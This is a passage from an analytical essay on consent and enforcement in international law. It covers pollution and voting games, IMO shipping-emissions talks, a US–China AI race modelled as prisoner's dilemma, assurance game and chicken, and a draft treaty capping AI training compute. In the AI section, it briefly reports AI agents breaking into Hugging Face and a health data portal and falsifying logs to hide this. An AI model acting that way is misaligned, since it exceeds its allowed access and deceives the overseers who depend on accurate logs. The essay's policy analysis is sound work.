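In the first row, penalties that have no effect appear to double the success rate. In the second, states attach penalties to eight of the hard treaties and two of the easy ones, because the hard ones need them, and penalties that help appear to do harm. Both ways of assigning penalties are plausible. Governments might well refuse penalties for anything they find difficult, but trade negotiators strengthened enforcement just as their agreements became more demanding. The association that Hoffman, Baral and colleagues found could therefore overstate or understate the effect of enforcement, and adding more studies with the same weakness would not correct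 the error.

The methods used on Article VIII can reduce the problem but depend on their own assumptions. Researchers cannot assign treaties and penalties at random, so the most informative comparison may be a single treaty whose penalties change while its rules and members stay the same. The tanker rules do not quite fit, because the requirement and the penalty changed together. The World Trade Organization comes closer, because its rules stayed in force after it lost its Appellate Body in 2019, but a losing member can now escape authorised retaliation. If penalties matter as much as Downs and colleagues believe, members should have broken the rules more often since then, especially where complying is expensive. Researchers would still have to separate the effect of losing the Appellate Body from that of the tariff disputes that began in 2018.

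## Binding states without their consent

Penalties for breaking a rule do not apply to a state that never accepted the rule, so some scholars want international law to rely less on consent. Guzman argues on economic grounds that if every affected state has to agree, a single state that stands to lose can block a change that would leave states as a whole better off. He calls this the consent problem.

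### One loser out of ten

Suppose ten states share a sea and one of them pollutes it. A rule against the pollution would benefit each of the other nine by 10 points and leave the polluter 20 points worse off. Together the ten would gain 70 points (90 − 20), but the polluter refuses to consent, so the pollution continues.

Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. A change is a Kaldor-Hicks improvement if the winners gain more than the losers lose, as they would here. Guzman objects that requiring consent limits states to Pareto improvements, which are much rarer.

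The nine could compensate the polluter for agreeing. If each gave 2.5 points, the polluter would receive 22.5, for a net gain of 2.5, and each of the nine would keep 7.5. With suitable compensation, any Kaldor-Hicks improvement can become a Pareto improvement. Guzman describes TRIPS partly in these terms, since rich countries offered access to their markets in return for stronger patents and copyrights.

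But the polluter has little reason to settle for 22.5. The other nine states would be better off paying up to 90 than losing the rule, so the polluter can hold out for 60 or 80, or exaggerate what its factories are worth. The talks may collapse while the ten states argue over how to divide the 70 points.

Each of the nine states also has reason to let the others pay, because clean water would reach all of them whoever paid. Three states could pay 7 points each and still have a net gain of 3 each, while the other six would gain 10 each without paying. Every state would rather be one of the six, just as every state in Barrett's treaty game would rather stay outside the treaty.

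A clause that cancelled the deal unless all nine paid would discourage this, if the nine believed it. A similar threat would not work on the polluter, which would be happy to see the rule cancelled. Guzman makes the same point about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Some of the states that stayed out may have preferred having no treaty to joining it, so requiring everyone to join could have destroyed the treaty.

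### Taking away the alternative

States sometimes get a reluctant government's consent by changing what happens if it refuses. In 1958, a United Nations conference recognised that states were overfishing the high seas but could not agree on how to stop it. Iceland then claimed exclusive fishing rights up to 12 miles from its coast, and British trawlers ignored the claim. Iceland cut their fishing lines and boarded ships until Britain accepted the limit in 1961. Iceland later extended its claim to 50 miles. The International Court of Justice ruled for Britain in 1974, but Iceland extended the claim again in 1975, to 200 miles.

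Other coastal states did the same. By 1982, 55 claimed 200-mile economic zones and another 22 claimed fishing zones of that width. The United States, Japan and the Soviet Union had opposed such claims, but they could no longer keep the old freedom to fish by refusing to sign a treaty. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea accepted the 200-mile zones.

Guzman thinks TRIPS also worked this way, because the WTO replaced the old trading system and developing countries could not carry on as before.

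This method requires the power to remove the existing arrangement. Iceland could turn a shared resource into one it controlled by keeping foreign trawlers away from its coast. A state can't do the same with a stable climate, because it can't separate its share from everyone else's.

### Agreeing to be outvoted

States can also consent to a procedure before they know what it will produce. Suppose the ten states expect to vote on ten rules like the one above, and each state will lose from one of them. If every rule needs unanimous consent, all ten rules fail. If a majority can decide, all ten pass, and each state gains 10 points from nine rules and loses 20 from one, for a net gain of 70. Each state should therefore accept majority voting, even though it would have vetoed one of the rules.

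This works only if states take turns losing. A state that expected to lose every vote would be 200 points worse off and would reject the procedure. A state that loses a vote has good reason to obey if the others can shut it out of later gains, but much less reason if those gains are public goods that it would enjoy anyway.

Parties to the Montreal Protocol can vote to speed up the phase-out of a chemical that the protocol already covers, and the change binds even those that voted against it. The vote requires a two-thirds majority that includes majorities of both the developing and the other countries voting. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Pavel cites the protocol as evidence that majority decisions work, but the parties have generally agreed on faster phase-outs by consensus, so the procedure has hardly been tested against a determined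 minority. The possibility of a vote may still have helped, since a lone objector knows that the others could outvote it.

Pavel's other example, the International Whaling Commission, is weaker. Three-quarters of its voting members can change the catch limits, but a member that objects in time is exempt. Norway objected to the commission's ban on commercial whaling and still hunts whales. Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling.

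The European Union has gone furthest in binding states without their consent. *The Consent Problem in International Law* (Guzman, 2011) treats it as the one conspicuous exception to the problem, because its institutions can make some decisions over a member's objection. But its members consented to this by treaty, and Britain's departure showed that they can withdraw.

UN Security Council decisions also rest on advance consent, since states accept the Council's authority when they join the United Nations. Patrik Johansson, whom Guzman cites, counted 477 resolutions that the Council adopted under its binding powers from 1946 to the late 2000s, only 21 of them during the Cold War. Nearly all concerned particular conflicts rather than global problems, and most targeted small, weak or unpopular states.

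### Rules without an agreement behind them

A few rules bind states that never agreed even to a procedure. Peremptory norms (*jus cogens*) are rules that no state may set aside, even by treaty. The bans on genocide, slavery and torture are the usual examples. Guzman thinks these norms do good but cannot help much with new problems, because there is no accepted way to create new ones. Under the Vienna Convention, the international community "as a whole" must recognise such a norm, which would be hard to show for a disputed limit on emissions.

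Custom is less strict about consent. A state can escape a new custom as a persistent objector, but it has to object openly and consistently, starting before the rule becomes law. A country that becomes independent later cannot escape the rule this way, even though it could not have objected while the rule was forming. Guzman therefore rejects the idea, which Besson accepts, that a state consents to custom by staying silent.

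| Source of the rule | Prior consent to the procedure? | Way out for a state that disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| **Montreal Protocol adjustment** | Yes, by joining the protocol | Leave the protocol |
| **Whaling Commission vote** | Yes, by joining the commission | Object in time, or leave |
| **Security Council decision** | Yes, by joining the United Nations | A veto, for the five permanent members |
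| **Custom** | No | Object persistently while the rule is forming |
| **Peremptory norm** | No | None |

### Climate duties outside the climate treaties

Custom became more important to the climate problem in July 2025, when the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on what states must do about greenhouse gases. The court held that custom requires every state to take care to prevent significant harm to the environment and to cooperate with others in doing so. These duties "are the same for all States", whether or not they belong to the climate treaties.

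The court did not extend the treaties to states outside them. It said that states "are not required to conclude treaties", though they must try in good faith to find suitable forms of collective action. A state outside the treaties may in some cases fulfil its customary duties by cooperating as a member would. If it does not, it has the full burden of showing that its policies meet those duties. A member's full compliance with the treaties suggests that it is substantially complying with custom too, but does not guarantee it.

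According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025), this is significant because states may leave the treaties, as the United States did with the Paris Agreement. After the opinion, a state that stays out of the climate treaties and does little about its emissions can no longer assume it is acting lawfully.

The International Court of Justice's advisory opinion on climate change has altered a free rider's legal position more than its practical one. Advisory opinions are not binding, and the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in the 1980s. Customary law also requires due care, and how much care a state owes depends partly on its means. The opinion gives critics a legal argument against a free rider, but it does not provide an agreed figure for how much that state must cut its emissions.

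### Working around the law

States that can't get everyone's consent may stop trying to make law at all. In *The Decay of Consent*, Krisch (2014) examined competition law, climate change and terrorist financing to see whether states were turning to law that binds without consent. He found that international law had mostly kept the consent requirement. But governments were relying more on informal bodies and unilateral action, where consent matters less and some states often have much more say than others.

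Competition law shows how a government can act alone. In 2001, the European Commission blocked General Electric's purchase of Honeywell, although both companies were American and the United States had approved the deal. The Commission needed no treaty because the companies wanted to sell in Europe.

The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, has only about forty members, and its recommendations are not legally binding. But it publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks are wary of dealing with listed countries. Governments with no seat on the task force have changed their laws to get off the lists or stay off them.

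Benvenisti and Downs's *Comment on Nico Krisch* highlights Krisch's concern that such arrangements increasingly serve a few powerful states. Guzman is more hopeful about rules that are not formally binding. To address the consent problem, he wants governments to give more weight to the standards and rulings of international organisations and tribunals, even when they have not agreed to them. The task force's example suggests that this can work if a country that ignores a standard loses something, such as access to foreign banks. A recommendation to cut emissions carries no such penalty unless states add one.

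### Pavel's case against unlimited consent

Guzman and Krisch both treat consent as a rule that protects states but makes common problems harder to solve. Pavel argues that unlimited consent does not even protect states well. A state is sovereign only if others respect its borders and its right to govern itself, and it cannot count on that if every other state is free to decide which rules to accept.

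The argument comes from Immanuel Kant's account of people living without public institutions. They have rights but disagree about what those rights cover. The strong impose their own interpretation, and nobody can be sure that others will show restraint. Pavel thinks states face the same difficulties. In the turbot dispute, for example, Canada used its freedom to withdraw from the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction, so Spain could not get a ruling on whether Canada had violated Spain's rights.

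Pavel proposes a revised Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties rather than a single world government. States would still need to consent to ordinary treaties, but they would decide some matters by majority or supermajority. These might include climate change, shared resources such as the deep seabed, the use of force, and protection from the worst abuses. States would also have to submit their disputes to impartial settlement.

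Kant's argument supports the less ambitious part of this proposal. States need some shared rules that none can opt out of, such as the rule that they must keep their treaties, but it does not follow that a majority should set each country's emissions. A state could accept common rules on borders and courts, feel more secure because of them, and still reasonably want a veto over its energy policy.

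Under the plan, the International Law Commission would draft the convention, and willing states would then negotiate and adopt it. Once enough states had joined and enough time had passed, its rules would become custom and bind all states.

The last stage is the weakest. In a 1969 case that Pavel describes, Denmark and the Netherlands argued that custom bound West Germany to a rule from a seabed treaty it had not ratified. The International Court of Justice rejected this argument because the treaty had been in force only since 1964 and too few states had ratified it. Even if a new convention had more time and more members, a state that disliked it could object from the first draft onwards and claim to be a persistent objector. The plan would then bind states that had not cared enough to object, but not the states it was designed to bind.

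Pavel could answer that the existing Vienna Convention took much the same route, since France and the United States treat many of its rules as custom without having ratified it. But that convention mostly wrote down what states were already doing, whereas the new one would take away a power they use all the time.

Pavel also replies that international law has changed radically before, as when states created the United Nations or gave the WTO compulsory dispute settlement with an Appellate Body. Those changes happened because the states concerned agreed to them, and the United States has since disabled the Appellate Body by withholding its agreement.

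### A majority that did not vote

The rational-choice account leads to a more basic objection, that winning a vote gives the majority no power over a state that loses it. Recent negotiations over shipping emissions have tested this objection. The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, can change its pollution rules by a two-thirds vote of the states that belong to the relevant treaty. In April 2025 its members approved draft rules that would set a standard for ships' fuel and charge ships for emissions above a limit.

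According to The Maritime Executive's *Trump Takes Aim at IMO and the Net Zero Framework at the UN* (2026), the United States warned in October 2025 that countries backing the plan could face sanctions, tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions on ships' crews, and it threatened sanctions on individual officials. That month, governments approved a Saudi motion to postpone the decision for a year.

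The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* (2026) reports that by autumn 2026, observers thought at least two-thirds of the states supported a central system for pricing emissions. A group of oil producers, including Saudi Arabia and Russia, wanted any plan to be based on consensus (their case is summarised in National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework*, 2026). In early December, delegates approved a text that weakened the earlier measures, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). They then put off adopting any rules until 2027. No carbon price is expected before 2029, according to MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026).

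The example of the ten states and the polluted sea shows how a threat can defeat a popular rule. Suppose the rule needs seven votes to pass, and the polluter threatens to take 1 point from every state that votes for it. The rule is worth 10 points to each of the other nine states, so they still want it to pass. But if seven or more others vote for the rule, it passes without a state's vote, and if five or fewer do, it fails even with that vote. In either case, a state that votes for the rule loses a point without changing the result. It gains by voting for the rule only if it expects exactly six others to do so. A threat much smaller than the benefit at stake can therefore block the rule, although a secret ballot would make the threat harder to carry out.

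This may not fully explain the delay, since some governments had their own doubts about the plan's cost and design. But the United States helped to stop a decision even though it had no veto. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in 2026 that "there is no global government", which is also Posner's premise.

The case also offers some support for majority rules. The United States could have let the others adopt the charge and then ignored it. It fought the plan instead, probably because the charge would have affected American trade even without US consent. Ships call at foreign ports, which can detain those that break the rules, as they did with oil tankers. Shipowners who expected other countries to enforce the charge would also have started ordering different ships. A rule can change what companies and governments expect of one another even if one powerful state rejects it, as long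 as enough others are willing to apply it.

### Whom a majority can bind

Small states are easier to bind because they usually depend more on trade and aid from other states. This makes majority rule more practical than the rational-choice objection suggests, but also more dangerous.

A consent requirement blocks bad rules as well as good ones. For example, it would let the tenth state block a rule that, like the rule against pollution, made that state lose 20 points but gave the other nine only 1 point each, a net loss of 11.

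| Gain to each of nine states | Loss to the tenth | Total | If all must consent | If a majority decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10** | 20 | +70 | Fails | Passes |
| **1** | 20 | −11 | Fails | Passes |

Under majority voting, the tenth state loses 20 points in both cases. It can threaten the others or refuse to comply if it is strong, but a weak state may have to accept even the harmful rule. Besson defends consent partly for this reason.

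Pavel replies that consent gives weak states little protection now. The United States threatened to reduce access to its markets for Brazil, India and others if they rejected TRIPS. It also threatened to cut aid to countries that would not promise to refrain from surrendering Americans to the International Criminal Court. These examples are persuasive, but the shipping talks suggest that voting would not end such pressure, because powerful states would press weaker ones over their votes instead of over signing treaties.

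Voting would still help weak states in some cases. Several Pacific islands want a mandatory charge on shipping that the United States and Saudi Arabia oppose. Because each island state has one vote, they have more influence in London than their size would suggest. Tuvalu's transport minister said after the December talks that his country would consider going to the International Court of Justice, according to WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026).

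Pavel accepts that majority voting protects states only if their rights are already secure, and that it would otherwise reproduce existing inequalities of power. The proposal therefore includes a declaration of states' rights and compulsory dispute settlement. Weak states would be unwise to give up their right to withhold consent before these protections were working, and the states best able to block the protections need them least.

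## Advanced AI as a collective action problem

The United States and China lead in advanced AI, and they are among the states hardest to bind by majority vote. Their companies build most of the strongest AI systems, known as frontier models. Other states could hardly force either country to slow down, so the two will hold back only if each chooses to.

The case for holding back became easier to make in July 2026. Nearly 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during tests by the American company OpenAI. The US-funded broadcaster VOA reports that the agents falsified logs to hide their actions, and that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Some researchers fear much worse. *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, in The Straits Times, reports that Evan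 Hubinger, a safety executive at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills humanity by the end of the decade at more than 10 per cent.

### Three versions of the race

Suppose two states each decide whether to pause, by stopping their companies from building more capable models, or to advance. With the same payoffs as in the polluted sea example, each state gets 3 if both pause and 1 if both advance. If only one advances, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. This is the prisoner's dilemma again. Each state gets more by advancing, whatever the other does, so both advance.

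These payoffs leave out the danger. Suppose that if one or both states advance, each state's expected payoff falls by 3 points. This could reflect a 3 per cent chance of a disaster that would lower each state's payoff by 100. As before, State A's payoff comes first.

| | State B pauses | State B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **State A pauses** | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |
| **State A advances** | 2, −3 | −2, −2 |

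If B pauses, A now does better by pausing, since it gets 3 instead of 2. If B advances, A still does better by advancing, because if it paused, the danger would exist anyway and A would fall behind. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Neither state wants to cheat on a partner that pauses, but each may advance because it fears that the other will.

If A thinks B will pause with probability *p*, pausing is worth 6*p* − 3 to A and advancing is worth 4*p* − 2, so A should pause if *p* is at least 0.5. The greater the danger, the less confident A needs to be. If any advance took 5 from each state's payoff, A would need to be only 25 per cent sure that B would pause. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) likewise argues that restraint is rational only for a state that is confident enough that its rival is restrained too. Wagman thinks the two countries share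 an interest in avoiding catastrophe, since neither would gain from losing control of systems that can evade oversight or build their own successors.

The danger might instead come mainly from the race, if each state skips safety tests to stay ahead. Suppose each state loses 1 point if there is one advance, but 5 if there are two.

| | State B pauses | State B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **State A pauses** | 3, 3 | −1, 4 |
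| **State A advances** | 4, −1 | −4, −4 |

Now A wants to advance if B pauses, and to pause if B advances. This is the game of chicken, named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other to see who swerves first. Each state wants the other to pause, so each gains by seeming unwilling to pause itself.

Evidence that B will pause makes A more willing to pause in the assurance game, but in chicken A should advance once it is more than 75 per cent sure that B will pause. An inspection that proved B's restraint would therefore help in the assurance game and could do harm in chicken.

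After meeting President Xi Jinping in September 2026, President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A leader might say this in a game of chicken, in a prisoner's dilemma, or because they saw little danger, so the remark does not show which game Trump thinks he is playing.

### What governments believe

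These numbers are illustrative, and nobody can measure the real payoffs. Governments act on their beliefs about the risk, and small differences in belief can change their best choice. Suppose both governments agree that each would lose 100 points in a disaster and that any advance could cause one. A government that puts the chance at 3 per cent is in the assurance game. A government that puts it at 1 per cent expects to lose only 1 point by advancing, so advancing while the other pauses is worth 4 points to it, compared with 3 for pausing.

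One sceptical government is enough to prevent a pause. If B puts the chance at 1 per cent, it advances whatever A does. A puts the chance at 3 per cent and would have paused if B had shared that estimate. But A knows that B will advance, so it advances too, because it prefers a payoff of −2 to one of −3.

Trump has publicly called the broader alarm about AI a "hoax", according to *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) in the Indian newspaper The Tribune. Xi, by contrast, has said that both countries have a responsibility to keep AI under human control. The article suggests that Beijing may be happy to claim the moral high ground while conceding nothing on capability. But before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that this was also China's position (Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*).

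States have accepted unusual limits out of fear before. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that governments let international inspectors into their nuclear facilities because they strongly believed that nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. President Kennedy reportedly thought the Cuban missile crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of leading to nuclear war. Finke assumes that governments ready to negotiate limits on AI would take its risks about as seriously as those governments took nuclear war. That is plausible for governments that are ready to negotiate, but Trump's statements suggest that the United States is not.

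### The American lead

Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, citing a 2026 estimate by Emberson. Trump claimed in September that the lead was at least a year and perhaps eighteen months. By Finke's figure, China would catch up in about seven months if the United States paused alone and China kept up its pace.

A lead also makes a joint pause less attractive to the leading state. Suppose State A is so far ahead that it would get 4 points, instead of 1, if both states advanced and there were no danger. It would then prefer the race to a joint pause, which is worth 3 points. If an advance by either or both states carries an expected loss of 3 points for each, A again prefers a joint pause to a race. But A has to be 80 per cent sure that State B will pause before it is better off pausing too, compared with 50 per cent when the states were level.

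The trailing state has its own reason to hesitate, because a freeze might keep it in second place. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US National Security Council official quoted by VOA, says China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. Trump told reporters that China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was ahead. The leading state can thus see a proposed freeze as a way to take away its lead, while the trailing state sees it as a way to make that lead permanent.

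### How AI differs from ozone and climate

According to Finke, AI might cause human extinction, like nuclear and biological weapons, and restricting it could mean giving up short-term economic gains, as with environmental rules. The table compares AI with the two environmental problems that Barrett contrasted.

| | Ozone | Climate | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **States that must act first** | The main producers of the chemicals | Many large emitters | The United States and China |
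| **Benefit of acting alone** | Large enough to justify the cost for industrial countries | Small compared with the cost | Possibly none, if a rival goes on |
| **What a state gains by not acting** | Continued sales of the chemicals | Cheaper energy | A possible lead over its rivals |

Enforcement is easier because few states are at the frontier. In Barrett's model, two states can credibly threaten to punish each other, while a larger group would rather forgive. But this advantage may not last. Finke allows for the possibility that some states outside an agreement could develop frontier AI despite having much less capability than the leaders.

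Like climate change, advanced AI could harm everyone, but one state's restraint may not reduce the harm in the same way. A country that cuts its emissions slows warming a little whatever the others do. In the assurance game, a single state's advance causes the entire expected loss of 3, so a state that pauses alone prevents none of it. Economists call this a weakest-link problem because the least careful participant determines how safe everyone is. In chicken, a state that pauses alone reduces the loss to each from 5 to 1.

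AI probably differs from climate change most in the private gains from leading. A country that free rides on others' emissions cuts saves money, but it does not usually become a threat to the countries that paid for them. A lead in AI might be useful in war, espionage or cyberattacks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has argued that American companies must stay ahead because their lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers are using (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). A government that thinks this way sees a pause as a security risk as well as a loss of income.

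The Montreal Protocol used trade restrictions to draw states into the treaty. The United States also has something to withhold, since China wants its advanced chips, but it has mostly restricted them to protect its lead rather than to bargain for Chinese restraint. Its leverage may be shrinking. Bessent said China had ordered few of the chips it was allowed to buy while it tried to develop its own.

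### What governments had agreed by December 2026

| Agreement | Did the United States and China take part? | Does it bind states? |
|---|---|---|
| **US–China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026** | Both | Apparently not |
| **US–China understandings at Shenzhen, November 2026** | Both | No sign that they do |
| **Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026** | Neither | No |
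| **Council of Europe convention on AI, 2024** | The United States signed, but China took no part in the negotiations | Only those that ratify it, once it is in force |
| **UN scientific panel and dialogue, 2025** | Both are members of the UN | No |

The two leading powers, the United States and China, held government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. The current round began with Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. The South China Morning Post (2026) reported afterwards that China's foreign ministry had confirmed plans for a formal dialogue on AI. Both governments said the visit had produced "strategic stability", but Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, compared their accounts and concluded that they meant different things by the term.

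When Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, the two governments set up the dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House's version, which calls the technology "super intelligence" at Trump's insistence. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives much the same account. The White House announced the results in a fact sheet, while China listed them as "deliverables and understandings" (China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026)). A treaty requires an intent to create legal duties, and neither description suggests that the governments had one.

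The governments also had not settled what they would report. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be for one to notify the other. The Tribune contrasts the channel with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, when both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like.

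Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump announced that they would develop "joint guardrails" for AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that Trump did not explain what the guardrails would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. In its account, China promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

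Bessent reported the most specific result, which was that the leaders had agreed not to let AI launch a major military operation without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how it would work. Without a text, each government can decide for itself what counts as a major operation and how much a human must do to be involved.

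Other states have asked for more. On 21 September, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Union issued a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators access, and they want governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI reaches certain levels of capability. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (Anews, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026).

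The appeal does not propose a slowdown, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that it creates no agency and sets no thresholds. The original signatories did not include Britain, France, India, Japan, South Korea or the two leading powers. Most of the countries that signed have no leading AI company to restrain, so they would give up little under strict rules but could still be harmed by an American or Chinese system. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, cited AI's cross-border risks as a reason for signing.

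Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group in Berlin, objects that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. He thinks the European Union and the United States could restrain them sooner by enforcing existing laws, including those against hacking (cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*). Enforcing these laws would not require other states' consent, but a government that fears losing the AI race has the same reason to enforce them weakly against its own companies as to refuse a treaty.

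The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, produced the only treaty on the list. The convention opened for signature in September 2024 and requires parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not cover national defence, lets parties exempt activities that protect national security, and leaves out most research on systems not yet in use. A state could comply fully while its companies trained ever more powerful models, so the convention has almost no depth as a restraint on the race.

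In 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a dialogue among governments, but neither can give orders to states. The panel released its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, covering AI safety and the risk of losing human control (WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026)). The Tribune reports that, in the panel's view, the Hugging Face break-in had exposed the "unravelling" of existing safeguards.

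The panel could matter despite its lack of power, because governments' beliefs about the risk help determine which game they are playing. If it convinced both leading powers that the expected loss was 3 points rather than 1, each would be willing to pause if the other did, without any threat of punishment. It will probably struggle to convince Trump, who has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

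### First steps or easy promises

This record can be read hopefully. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer set no limits on any chemical, but states agreed on limits in Montreal two years later. Chayes and Chayes expected loose agreements to lead to stricter ones in this way. If the United States and China are in an assurance game, talking is more useful than it would be in a prisoner's dilemma, because each mainly needs to learn whether the other shares its fears. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA before the Shenzhen meeting that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. The analysts CBS News cites saw value in the new working groups, which could help keep disputes from escalating.

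McGuire is less hopeful and thinks the September results may already be close to the limit of what relations between the two countries allow. On this reading, governments have agreed only where agreement requires little of them, like the orchestras in Downs and colleagues' analogy that play easier music. Bessent said the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition". Three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

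Keeping the military understanding could still become a disadvantage. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI so that they can make decisions faster than their enemies. A strict rule that a person must approve each major action would slow those decisions more than a rule that lets a commander accept whatever the machine recommends.

So far the record fits McGuire's reading better, since no item on the list has required either power to give up a model it wanted to build. But the ozone negotiations would have looked much the same in 1985, and the US–China dialogue was only months old in December 2026. The incident channel may be the first real test. A government that reported a serious failure by one of its companies would be showing a rival where its systems were weak. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well the two sides protect such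 information.

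## Could an agreement to limit advanced AI enforce itself?

The incident channel commits the United States and China to little more than talking. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would commit them to much more. Its parties would stop developing more capable general-purpose AI until somebody knew how to safely build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks. That could take decades. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concede that governments do not yet have the political will to sign such a treaty.

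Parts of the draft could be self-enforcing, because no state would gain by breaking them, while others rely on force.

### Two governments in charge

The draft gives control to an executive council whose first members are the United States and China. The council acts only when both agree, and each can veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the agreement day to day. They could admit other states later.

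Member states outside the council consent once, when they join. The council can then amend the treaty without their vote, though they may suggest changes. They would be consenting to amendments in advance, as UN members do to the Security Council's decisions.

The limits apply to the number of calculations, or operations, that computers perform while training a model.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
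|---|---|
| **Up to 10²²** | Developers need no approval |
| **10²² to 10²⁴** | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve |
| **More than 10²⁴** | No party may allow it, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine |

A French company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would therefore need written permission from an American and a Chinese inspector. The upper limit is strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had already taken about three times as many operations. People could keep using existing models, but developers could retrain them only slightly.

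Counting operations is not enough, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same results with fewer. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and no inspector would have to approve it. The draft therefore also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. Inspectors would interview researchers and keep track of where they worked.

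### Counting chips

Training the most advanced AI models takes thousands of specialised chips, which are easier to monitor than ideas. Within 120 days, each party to the agreement would have to find every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (chips made by the American company Nvidia) and put it in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many.

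Inspectors would monitor these facilities in person and with cameras and power measurements. If they could not determine what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch those chips off. The technical body would also track new chips from the factory onwards. Any factory it could not monitor would have to stop making them.

The United States and China would each check compliance with their own intelligence agencies, and the technical body would pass them everything it learned. Any party could also ask for a challenge inspection of a suspected secret site. The host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, but only after the council had approved the inspection by consensus, so either power could block an inspection on its own territory.

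### From sanctions to force

A party accused of cheating has five days to explain itself. If the council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, make the violator give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls protective actions, which range from cyberattacks to military strikes on data centres. But the council acts by consensus, so either the United States or China could veto a finding against itself, much as permanent members of the Security Council can.

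To get around the veto, the draft lets any party with credible evidence of a forbidden project take protective action on its own as a last resort, and has the council review the action afterwards. The other parties promise not to treat a justified strike as aggression or retaliate for it. A government whose data centre has just been bombed is unlikely to keep that promise. Barrett and Dannenberg doubted that states would even keep a promise not to answer tariffs with tariffs.

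Members could use the same measures against states that never joined. They would refuse to sell those states AI chips or chipmaking machines, and could attack their projects. A treaty cannot create duties for a state outside it, so Scher and colleagues appeal to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter and argue that it may require pre-emptive action. This greatly extends Article 51, which is about responding to an armed attack, because training a model is not an armed attack. They also cite the Israeli and American bombing of Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Such precedents are evidence that states sometimes use force in this way, but not that the law allows it.

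| | Say over the rules | Who checks | If it builds forbidden AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States and China** | Each can veto any change | Each other | The council cannot act without the accused's agreement, but any party may act alone |
| **Other members** | They accept the rules on joining, but have no vote on amendments | American and Chinese inspectors, and the technical body | Sanctions, loss of chips or force |
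| **States that never joined** | None | Foreign intelligence agencies | Sanctions or force, in addition to the refusal of chips |

Under the draft, two governments acting together would enforce the agreement on most of the world, as a world government would if one existed. No higher authority could enforce it on those two, and neither could safely bomb the other, so the agreement would have to be self-enforcing between them.

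### A pause with a clock

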